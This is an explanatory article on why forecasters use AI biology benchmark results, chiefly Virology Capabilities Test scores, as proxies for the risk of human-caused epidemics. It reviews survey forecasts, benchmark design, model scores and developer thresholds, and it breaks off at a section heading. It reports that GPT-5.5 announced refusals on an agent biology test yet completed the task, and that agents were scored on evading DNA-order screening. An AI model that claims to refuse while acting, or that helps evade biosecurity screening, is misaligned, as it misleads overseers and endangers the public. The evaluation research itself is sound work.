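# AI Capability Milestones as Stand-ins for Biological Risk in Forecasting Questions

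## Why forecasters ask about AI capabilities instead of epidemics

Judgemental forecasting means assigning a probability to a stated future event and later checking it against what happened. Researchers who study biological risk would most like forecasts of epidemics that people cause, accidentally or deliberately, and want to know whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes them more likely. But these epidemics are so rare that a forecaster may never find out whether a forecast was any good. Researchers therefore often ask about something they can observe sooner, such as the year an AI system will match expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A stated level of measured performance like this is called a capability milestone.

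The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey in which the institute put both sorts of question to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Anyone with the test and a model can check whether AI has reached that level, though no one can yet verify either risk estimate.

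### Questions, resolution criteria and proxies

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it resolves as yes, no or a number. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of the forecasting platform Metaculus require criteria that leave little room for discretion. Question writers should define their terms, name a source that will still exist when the question resolves, and say what happens if the source disappears. The guidelines also include the Clairvoyance Test, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because two clairvoyants could see the same future and still disagree about the answer. Metaculus suggests breaking it into questions with definite answers, such as whether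 the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

"Will AI make bioterrorism easier?" fails in the same way, because it leaves open for whom, by how much, and compared with what. A question writer can fix it only by asking about a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for what matters.

Forecasters use proxies to avoid delay as well as vagueness. Even a precise question about 2050 gives no feedback until 2050. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for AI systems that look for informative questions, includes instructions for dealing with this delay. For nuclear safety in 2050, the instructions suggest nearer indicators such as the number of nuclear weapons or nuclear accidents in the world. Ideally, two people who disagree about the distant outcome would both consider the indicator informative, so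 they would disagree less once they knew the answer.

### What language models might add to biological risk

The worry about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is mainly that they could let more people carry out biological attacks or make those attacks more destructive. Deliberate biological attacks have been very rare, and a common explanation is that few people have both the wish to carry one out and the skill and resources to succeed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warns that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He adds that people who already have expertise might be able to cause destruction on a larger scale.

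Early sceptics replied that a model could only repeat what a search engine would find. That objection has some force, but it assumes that finding facts is the hard part. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down, and a good part of it is working out why an experiment failed. A novice using a search engine has to guess which of a hundred pages is relevant to the failure, but can describe the failure to a chatbot and ask about it. The important measure is therefore uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone.

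In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), identifies three kinds of help a model might give: coaching a person through laboratory work, helping plan an operation and avoid detection, and helping identify a pathogen capable of causing an epidemic. Troubleshooting tests provide evidence about the first kind but little about the other two.

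### How little a quiet decade teaches

Why not simply ask about the epidemic and wait? Suppose that one forecaster holds that the risk is 0.3% every year and another that it is 1.5%, and suppose that each year is independent of the last. The second forecaster thinks the danger five times as great, a difference that ought to matter a good deal to a government. Ten years then pass without an epidemic. The probability of that on each view is:

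- at 0.3% a year, 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%;
- at 1.5% a year, 0.985¹⁰, or about 86%.

Both forecasters expected a quiet decade, so the quiet decade that followed is only weak evidence for the lower estimate. It favours that estimate by a factor of about 1.13, the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasters gave to a quiet decade. Someone who began the decade thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right would end it about 53% confident in the lower one. It would take about 190 quiet years to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

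An epidemic would be more informative, since one in a given year would favour the higher estimate by a factor of five. But the average wait for one is about 67 years on the higher estimate and about 333 on the lower, and the purpose of the forecast is to help prevent it. An epidemic also might not settle the question, because investigators would have to establish that people had caused it, and the long dispute over the origin of Covid-19 suggests how hard that can be.

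The calculation also makes the direct question look more informative than it is, because it assumes that the risk stays constant. AI models change within months. If 2026 passes without an epidemic, that is evidence about the models people could use in 2026, but only weak evidence about those of 2030. Information from years without an epidemic would therefore go partly out of date as it slowly accumulated. Righetti cites a report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, for the general point that checking predictions of rare events against the past provides little information.

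One remedy is to ask about a smaller and more likely harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Probabilities in that range are much easier to learn from than 0.3%. But the question covers harms of every kind, so it could resolve yes because of an event unrelated to biology, and it can't resolve no for 24 years.

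In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose another way around the delay, which they call reciprocal scoring. They would randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams and ask the teams to predict each other's median forecasts. The teams could get their scores within days, even on a question about engineered pandemics 25 years away. But the scores would measure how well the teams understood other forecasters, and the researchers themselves caution that such measures are imperfect substitutes for checking forecasts against events. They also suggest using clusters of early-warning indicators, each of which resolves objectively and has its own link to the long-run risk. An AI capability milestone is one such indicator, and its value depends almost entirely on how good that link is.

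### From a test score to mass deaths

Several steps separate a high test score from an epidemic, and any of them can fail. A model that scores well on written questions must also give useful advice to a person who needs help, that person must succeed in a laboratory, someone must carry out an attack, and the attack must kill a great many people.

A model that scores well on tests may still not give a novice good advice, because test questions include the relevant details and a novice may not know which details to mention. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, adds in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that users who need the model's help are poorly placed to notice when that help is wrong. Even with good advice, a user needs materials, equipment and practical skill to carry it out.

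People able to do the work may not want to. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. This makes it hard to infer risk directly from skill. Skill may still matter, because if many more people were capable, the very small fraction willing to attack could still include someone. An attack might also be stopped, or infect few people and die out.

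Righetti quantifies a chain of this kind for one scenario, an attack by an individual or a group of up to five. His model has six parameters: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Because the model multiplies these parameters, a large rise in one can have little effect if another is close to zero, and removing two barriers together can have a larger effect than the sum of removing each separately. He estimates that AI help with both laboratory work and planning would raise the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13% for the second figure.

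That range is wide. Righetti defines the laboratory part of his scenario by the result of an experiment on people, in which 10% more science graduates manage to make a virus of a certain complexity. Anyone who starts from a model's test score instead has at least one more uncertain step to estimate.

### Three kinds of stand-in

Forecasters have used stand-ins from different points along this chain. The one closest to the beginning is a model's test score compared with human scores. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions on troubleshooting practical virology work. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on matched sets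 of questions. Researchers can easily obtain a score like this for every new model.

In a trial, experimenters randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI and count how many succeed at a task. A 2025 trial by the nonprofit Active Site involved 153 novices and eight weeks of laboratory work, and found no significant uplift. Trials measure something much closer to what a malicious novice would need, but Hindustan Times reports that four new frontier models with better biological capabilities appeared in the six months Active Site took to publish.

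The remaining stand-in is a developer's own declaration that a model has reached, or may have reached, a danger threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds as milestones to forecast. Declarations are attractive to forecast because they have definite dates. But the company usually writes the threshold, commissions the tests and judges the result, and being unable to rule out that a model can help is a much weaker finding than showing that it can. Forecasters who predict the date of a declaration therefore have to predict the company's caution as well as the model's ability.

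The discussion below focuses on how a model's score compares with people's scores. Trials and declarations are relevant mainly as ways to check whether the model's score means what forecasters think it means.

### What an easy answer costs

Karger and colleagues call the general problem a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions about long-run risks may take decades to resolve, while questions about indicators resolve quickly but are of debatable relevance. In the biological case, the nearer a question is to the test score on the chain from scores to deaths, the easier it is to resolve, but the less informative its answer is about deaths. By October 2026, researchers had long been able to score a model on the VCT, while the survey's question about an epidemic in 2028 remained open.

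There is some evidence that the loss of relevance is large. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) interviewed experts and superforecasters to find questions that would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions by "value of information", the amount by which a forecaster expects to revise a belief on learning the answer. The measure accounts for how likely each answer is, so a shocking event that almost no one expects scores low. A question about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response scored 6.34% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.14% for one about machines reaching parity with human intelligence, a popular topic on forecasting platforms. The superforecasters generally favoured questions about concrete harms, whereas the experts gave more weight to questions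 about advanced capabilities and about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI.

The sample was only eight people, and extinction is a different outcome from an epidemic. A question about whether extinction-level pathogens had become feasible scored 1.37%, so a capability question with specific biological content can score better than a general one. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes a milestone will persuade skeptics, because the generalists were looking for actual harm, and a test score doesn't show any.

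### The charge that the claims are too vague to test

Critics of the debate over AI and biological weapons have complained more about claims that no one can check than about particular numbers. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published research and found it "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in its methods and transparency. The complaint is older than language models. Righetti quotes an earlier assessment that described the terrorism literature as full of "rather vague and imprecise predictions".

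A stronger criticism is that the warnings are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation would count against them. If someone says that AI "could" enable a catastrophic attack, even ten years without one would not contradict the claim. This is partly because catastrophic attacks are rare, so quiet years are likely even if the risk is real, and it is not always the fault of the person giving the warning. Quiet years also do not contradict a sceptic who says that the risk is negligible.

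Argument alone has done little to close the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group materially changed the other's views.

A resolvable milestone is meant to make a forecast possible to prove wrong. The forecaster has to name a test, a level of performance and a date, so anyone can compare the forecast with the result. Vague warnings and reassurances can seldom be checked this way. Most respondents to the 2025 survey, for example, expected AI to match the team of virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

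The survey's respondents made two claims, and only the first has been tested. They predicted when the milestone would arrive, and they were wrong. They also said that its arrival would come with a fivefold rise in the risk of an epidemic, but the milestone's arrival is no evidence for or against that. The second claim depends on the later steps towards an attack, where Peppin and colleagues think the research is weakest. They found no empirical study connecting access to information through language models with those steps. A sceptic can therefore accept that o3 matched the virologists and still regard the 1.5% as speculation, even though it is tied to a well-defined event.

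## The survey that asked when AI would match a team of virologists

The fivefold rise in risk and the missed date come from the same study. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, as TIME reported, and Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) published the results that July in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. One of the paper's thirteen authors, Seth Donoughe, is a research scientist at SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test. When the respondents forecast when AI might match virologists at troubleshooting, they did not know that Donoughe was already testing AI systems for that ability.

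### Who answered

The institute found its experts among faculty at top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (a network of researchers in that field), attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab (hands-on laboratory) biology, 11 in biosecurity alone, and 8 in wet-lab biology alone. In total, 35 reported wet-lab expertise, which was useful because the survey was about troubleshooting laboratory work. About 78% of the experts had a doctorate, and most had studied either a branch of biology (46%) or medicine (26%).

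These people were well placed to judge how hard it is to make a virus, but it is less clear that they could judge how fast AI would improve, since only the workshops, among the places where the institute looked for them, had an obvious connection to AI. The 22 superforecasters were invited for their records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They had shown skill at estimating probabilities but had no particular claim to expertise in viruses or AI.

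The Forecasting Research Institute calls this the largest study yet of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. Still, it surveyed only 46 people, and they were not a random sample of the world's biologists. Those who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity, or study biosecurity professionally, may well take the danger more seriously than colleagues who do neither. Faculty from molecular biology laboratories might take it less seriously. It is therefore hard to say how closely biologists in general would agree with the survey's medians.

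### What the institute asked them

All the risk questions concerned the same outcome, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Respondents gave a baseline estimate of how likely such an epidemic was. They also gave conditional forecasts, which are estimates of the probability if some other event has happened. The institute described thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached a certain capability level, and asked how the risk would change in each.

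Respondents had to assume that the evaluation took place in the first quarter of 2026. For the virology test, they were therefore in effect estimating how likely a human-caused epidemic of this size would be in 2028 if AI turned out in early 2026 to match the top team of virologists.

If the institute had not fixed the date, one respondent might have pictured AI passing the milestone in 2025 and another in the last weeks of 2027, when almost no time would remain for anyone to misuse the model. Their answers would then have differed even if they agreed about how dangerous such a model was. With the date fixed, everyone had to consider the same gap of at least 21 months between the test result and the start of 2028. The assumption doesn't specify what happens to AI during those months, so respondents had to decide that for themselves.

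In its main findings, the institute describes the virology milestone as AI "matching the performance of the top team of experts" on the VCT, but the caption to its chart of expected dates describes AI outperforming the top-performing team out of five. A tied score would satisfy only the first wording. Under either wording, AI had to at least match the best of five team scores, which is harder than matching the average team and probably much harder than matching a virologist working alone. Another scenario was strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats, which require long written answers.

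Finally, the institute asked when respondents expected AI to reach these levels. This question is separate from the conditional one, since a respondent could think that matching the virologists would be very dangerous but decades away.

### How much the risk rose

The median expert's answers were as follows. The last column shows the same figures as odds.

| What the respondent assumed | Yearly risk, median expert | About one in |
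|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (the baseline) | 0.3% | 333 |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% | 67 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% | 80 |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% | 250 |

Some of the other capabilities raised the median by about as much as the virology milestone did, and the institute reports that the superforecasters' results were much like the experts'. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% still leaves an epidemic very unlikely in any given year, but it is a large change in expected deaths. If every qualifying epidemic killed 100,000 people, roughly the minimum to qualify, the baseline would mean an average of 300 deaths a year and the conditional estimate would mean 1,500. Some epidemics would kill far more, so the true averages at these probabilities would be higher.

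TIME attributes the 0.3% to the "average survey respondent", but it is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. For very small probabilities, the median and the mean can be far apart. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. Their median is 0.3%, but their mean is about 2.3%, mostly because of the 10% answer. A median is a sensible choice here because one extreme answer can't move it much, but it doesn't show how many people hold extreme views or how extreme those views are.

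The institute's chart of the results includes a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the median, not the range of expert opinion. By one standard method, the interval for 46 answers runs from about the 17th smallest to the 30th smallest, which leaves out roughly the lowest third and the highest third of the answers.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey in which 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists answered a very similar question about 2028. This version also counted an outbreak that did $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, so even the middle half of the group disagreed by a factor of up to 200, far more than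 the fivefold rise in the 2025 survey. A group's median can therefore hide large disagreements about the danger, though the respondents might still agree on how much a particular AI capability would add to it.

### The influenza scenario and the safeguards

For the influenza questions, respondents instead supposed that AI had already enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus. This assumption is further along the chain from a test score to an epidemic.

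The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if half of all non-experts could make influenza, and at 1.5% if a model did well on a virology test. This is a little odd, because the first assumption seems more dangerous. The difference is small, and it may mean nothing when 46 people are giving rough estimates of rare events. Respondents may also have seen the virology milestone as a sign of broader abilities, which would help with pathogens other than influenza. Either way, these figures can't be relied on to within a quarter of a percentage point.

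The institute then asked how the risk would change with protections in place. These were of two sorts:

- **Protections on AI models.** Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep them proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter their parameters. They would also have to guard against jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse.
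- **Screening by suppliers of genetic material.** Major economies would require companies that make synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA built to order) to check their customers and look for suspicious orders. According to TIME, companies had no legal obligation to screen the sequences that customers sent them when the study appeared.

With both protections in place, the median expert's estimate for the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. That drop removed about nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the baseline. The estimate for the 10% scenario also fell back close to the baseline.

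The 0.4% estimate comes from the influenza scenario, where the starting point was 1.25%. Accounts of the survey often mention it close to the 1.5% figure, so a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the protections would lower 1.5% to 0.4%. The 0.4% also assumes that governments and companies have adopted the whole package. An expert who thought such laws unlikely could give that estimate without being reassured about the world as it was.

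### When respondents expected AI to get there

Most experts thought AI would probably reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. Williams and colleagues report that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030.

A forecast of this kind normally spreads probabilities over many years, and its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to have happened as not. Someone whose median was 2033 could still have given 2027 a fair chance. But anyone whose median was after 2030 thought AI had less than a 50% chance of matching a team of virologists during the 2020s.

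To answer the risk question, respondents had to imagine AI matching the virologists in early 2026, though most of them expected this to happen at least four years later. Conditional forecasts often require people to assume something they don't expect, and nothing is wrong with that in principle, but few of the respondents can have regarded the 1.5% as a description of the near future.

### How AI came to pass the milestone

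SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the VCT in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, and o3's results on the test became public the same month. In May, Justen (2025) published a broader comparison, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*. He ran 27 models from the major developers ten times each on eight biology benchmarks, including the text-only part of the VCT. The best score on that part more than quadrupled between the models of November 2022 and those of April 2025, and o3 scored twice as high as the expert virologists.

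SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* dates the start of AI's lead over individual virologists to February 2024, ten months before the first respondents answered the survey. SecureBio may have established this afterwards, by giving the finished test to older models. Either way, the respondents could not have looked up a score on the test, because nobody had published one.

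None of these comparisons showed whether AI had reached the milestone, because they all set AI against virologists working alone. Five virologists who pool their knowledge could do much better than any one of them, so o3's lead over the average individual might have disappeared against a team. Williams and colleagues say that they responded to the survey by giving the test to teams in a baselining study, which measures how well people do on a test to provide a human score to compare with a model's.

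The order of events suggests that respondents forecast when AI would match the top team before anyone knew that team's score, so they had to guess the score as well as how fast AI would improve. The institute's baselining study with SecureBio showed that o3 had matched the top team. The institute's chart dates o3's performance to April 2025, more than five years before the median respondent's date and about a year before the date that the risk question told respondents to imagine.

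Williams and colleagues state that language models have "already crossed this performance threshold". The institute is slightly more cautious in its own summary, writing that o3 matched a group of top-performing virologists. The chart's caption required AI to outperform the best team, so a match might not count. At most, this would delay the crossing until a slightly better model was released, and nobody seems to have argued that it makes the forecasts accurate.

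The institute also considers it likely that AI had met a second milestone, on long-form questions about creating biological threats. This is a weaker claim than the one it makes about the VCT, where researchers had compared the model's score with that of human teams. The institute's statement that AI achieved "some" of the capabilities within months of the survey therefore rests on one measured result and one probable one. No one had shown that AI had met the remaining scenarios.

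### What happened after publication

TIME, which broke the story, ran it under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The headline combines the experts' conditional forecast with the later finding about o3. No expert in the survey had looked at o3's results and concluded that pandemics were now five times as likely. TIME also noted that very rare events are especially difficult to forecast and that the respondents had misjudged the pace of AI progress. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive and another of the paper's authors, said more mildly that near-term AI capabilities "could meaningfully increase the risk" of a human-caused epidemic.

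The obvious next step was to tell the same respondents that AI had passed the milestone and see whether they now gave an estimate close to 1.5%. The institute told TIME that it planned to do so and that the work would take months.

The survey by Parry and colleagues is the closest to such a follow-up, although it was designed to study a laboratory trial and covered a different mix of people. They began planning it in August 2025 at the earliest, so their respondents answered after o3's results were public. The median was 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the earlier survey, which closed before those results came out. After respondents learned how little AI had helped novices in the trial, their median fell to 0.2%.

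Meanwhile, AI models kept improving on the tests. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters on biological content switched off. The model exceeded every expert human score SecureBio had on its static evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions about expert-level biology and biosecurity. The model's results on multi-step tasks were also strong, but SecureBio found them less conclusive.

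## Choosing the capability and the test

Most of the biology that AI models can do would hardly change the risk of an epidemic. A useful milestone concerns something that an attacker would need, that few people can do, and that a model could help with. Looking up published facts is a poor choice because search engines already make it easy. Having a well-equipped laboratory is also a poor choice because a chatbot can't provide one.

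Which abilities are scarce also depends on the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's flagship model, sets out two thresholds for biology. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main things novices lack. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without a person. For this threshold, OpenAI expects the main difficulties to include having original ideas and designing new pathogens, so it uses different tests. The 2025 survey covered epidemics caused by anyone, but its virology milestone is mainly relevant to novices.

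### The case for troubleshooting

Laboratory work often goes wrong in ways that written instructions don't cover. Someone then has to interpret an ambiguous result, often by eye, and decide what to change. In SecureBio's account of the VCT, a virologist recalls that doctoral students handle this by showing their pictures and notebooks to colleagues, some with twenty years' experience of a technique. A person secretly making a weapon would find it hard to ask for such help. A model that could provide it might therefore help people who can follow instructions but can't recover when the instructions fail.

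According to SecureBio, the VCT covers the problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail at without experienced guidance. This is a sensible basis for a test, but the virologists might underrate difficulties that they overcame years ago.

A common objection is that a person who can describe a failed experiment well enough to get a good answer must already know a fair amount of virology. SecureBio partly agrees but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point where only an experienced person could help.

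That seems plausible, but the reply also depends on a model's ability to teach a beginner over weeks or months, which the VCT doesn't measure. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Bryce Cai acknowledges that the test covers only single-turn conversations, in which the model gets the necessary information and answers once. A real user could ask follow-up questions, which might make the model more useful than its score suggests, but could also leave out a detail the model needs.

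### How SecureBio built the VCT

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged just under six years. It found many of them at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, and explaining the project there in person worked better than sending cold emails. In all, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work.

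Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts with web access and removed any that they could answer. This step matters for the argument about uplift, because a model's ability to answer a question that non-experts can already answer with a web search isn't evidence of uplift. After both steps, 322 questions remained, 221 with an image and 101 with only text.

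The questions cover virology methods that could be used for good or harm, and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cellular biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Researchers use all the tested techniques every day, and SecureBio stresses that the test doesn't measure hazard as such. Anyone who treats a VCT score as evidence about weapons therefore assumes that a model's skill with ordinary methods carries over to dangerous ones.

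A tester can run the VCT with open-ended answers or in multiple-choice form. SecureBio prefers a strict version of multiple choice, in which each scenario comes with four to ten statements and the model must select every true statement and no false ones. If Sᵢ is the set of true statements for question i and Ŝᵢ is the set that the model selects, then

accuracy = (number of questions for which Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ) ÷ (total number of questions).

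There is no partial credit. Guessing is almost useless, since even four statements allow 15 different non-empty selections, and ten allow 1,023.

This rule also makes differences between scores look larger than the differences in knowledge behind them. Suppose every question had seven statements and a test-taker judged each one independently. Someone who was right about 81% of the statements would get about 23% of the questions right (0.81⁷), and someone who was right about 92% would get about 56% (0.92⁷). The first result is close to the experts' average of 22.1%, and the second is close to the best models' scores in 2026. Real judgements aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that someone who knows the subject well can still score 22%. The strictness is partly justified, because a single wrong decision can ruin an experiment.

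### How the scores have risen

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in SecureBio's testing. OpenAI's o3 reached 43.8% by April 2025, and GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% in SecureBio's April 2026 tests. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported 59% for that model, 56% for Claude Mythos 5 and 47% for Claude Opus 4.8. SecureBio's figure for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was 57.8%. The testers used somewhat different methods, so a gap of one or two points between models means little.

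Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every expert who had taken the VCT, and GPT-5.5 later became the first OpenAI model to do so. The share of individual experts that a model outperforms had therefore reached its maximum, even though raw scores were only a little above 50%. Forecasters could no longer usefully ask when AI would beat 90%, 95% or 100% of virologists on the test.

SecureBio has also revised the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight model developer Reflection AI, describes a second version from July 2026. It has 279 questions, of which 107 are text-only (six more than in the original) and 172 include images (49 fewer). GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on both versions, with 57.7% on the new one. Another model's scores might differ, so a forecasting question that refers to "the VCT" without naming a version is now ambiguous.

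### What other tests measure

The VCT has many alternatives. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) compared the VCT with the two other public benchmarks that developers used most often.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology. It was designed to help researchers find ways to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg think many of its questions resemble a science quiz. It therefore measures recall, which sceptics have always said a search engine provides.

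LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests how useful a model would be as a biology research assistant. In its ProtocolQA section, the test-makers put an error into a published protocol (a set of laboratory instructions) and the model has to find what went wrong. This is closer to troubleshooting, but Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the ones people make. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They consider the VCT much more informative than the other two tests, though they thank four of the VCT's authors for feedback on the review.

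OpenAI uses a harder version of ProtocolQA, with 108 questions and written answers, and two tests it has not published. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results on all four of OpenAI's tests of laboratory knowledge. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some hazardous requests, it also calculates an upper limit by counting every refusal as a correct answer. The marks in the last column come from human experts' scores.

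| Test | What the model has to do | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select every true statement about a laboratory problem | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Fix an error in a published protocol | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit-knowledge test | Answer 60 four-option questions on know-how obscure to outsiders | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
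| TroubleshootingBench | Fix errors in 52 unpublished protocols that experts have used themselves | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra fell short only on ProtocolQA, which Ho and Berg thought less informative than the VCT. The experts did well on ProtocolQA, perhaps because the protocols are well known and the errors are obvious, so OpenAI's mark is high. A forecaster who chose this version of ProtocolQA in early 2025 could still have been waiting for an answer in September 2026, while one who chose the VCT and the same kind of mark would have had an answer by April 2025. Both could have described their milestone as "AI matches experts at laboratory troubleshooting", so the choice of test can move the apparent date of a milestone by more than a year.

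SecureBio has since made three unpublished tests that extend the VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers the routine methods that the VCT leaves out. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse. World Class Bio has 96 written-answer questions on knowledge that only a handful of leading experts have, which makes it more relevant to expert attackers.

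The pathogen test helps check whether skill with ordinary methods carries over to dangerous ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.9% on it, higher than on the VCT. Reflection AI ran it on 13 open-weight models, and all scored at least 48.3%, while the median expert scored below 31%. Experts also do better on this test than on the VCT, so its questions may be easier. But the results give no sign that models know much less about the more worrying viruses.

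### Longer tasks and AI agents

All these tests consist of separate questions, whereas a real project is a long series of connected decisions. Some newer tests therefore give a model a longer task. Anthropic's two long-form virology tasks, for example, test whether a model can plan the whole process of acquiring a virus. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one task and 0.872 on the other. Anthropic reports the best result from several versions of the model, so a margin of 0.002 and the choice of version could have decided the outcome of a forecasting question that used the 0.80 threshold.

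Other tests involve AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and carry out many steps by themselves. SecureBio's ABC-Bench tests them on designing DNA fragments, getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening, and programming a laboratory robot. Its ABLE test covers nine steps in redesigning a protein with specialised biological AI tools. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the organisation's work in 2025, reports that agents can use such tools effectively but don't apply their knowledge consistently across the whole sequence of steps.

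Results on ABC-Bench vary widely by task. Three of Reflection AI's 13 models passed the fragment-design task on every scored attempt, while the best score for evading screening was 46.2%. Each task used only ten DNA sequences, and other AI models graded the screening task. Reflection AI cautions that no one ordered or assembled any DNA, so a pass doesn't show that a supplier would have accepted the order or that the design would have worked.

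Refusals are harder to interpret on these tests. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on ABLE, the model often said it could not help but then completed part or all of the task. On one task, it announced a refusal in every run and still earned points. Counting all such runs as failures will underestimate the model's capability, but excluding them may leave very few runs to score.

Agent tests are still valuable, because a model that scores higher on a question-and-answer test can do worse on longer work. Claude Opus 5 scored three points higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the VCT. Anthropic then had each model plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein and ignore a close relative. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Anthropic gave Opus 5 two attempts. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one, and in the other it got stuck checking its own work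 and delivered nothing. Three runs are very few, and the project did not involve viruses or troubleshooting, but the results are a reason not to treat a slightly higher VCT score as a sign that a model would be more useful in practice.

### Why a high score proves less than a low one

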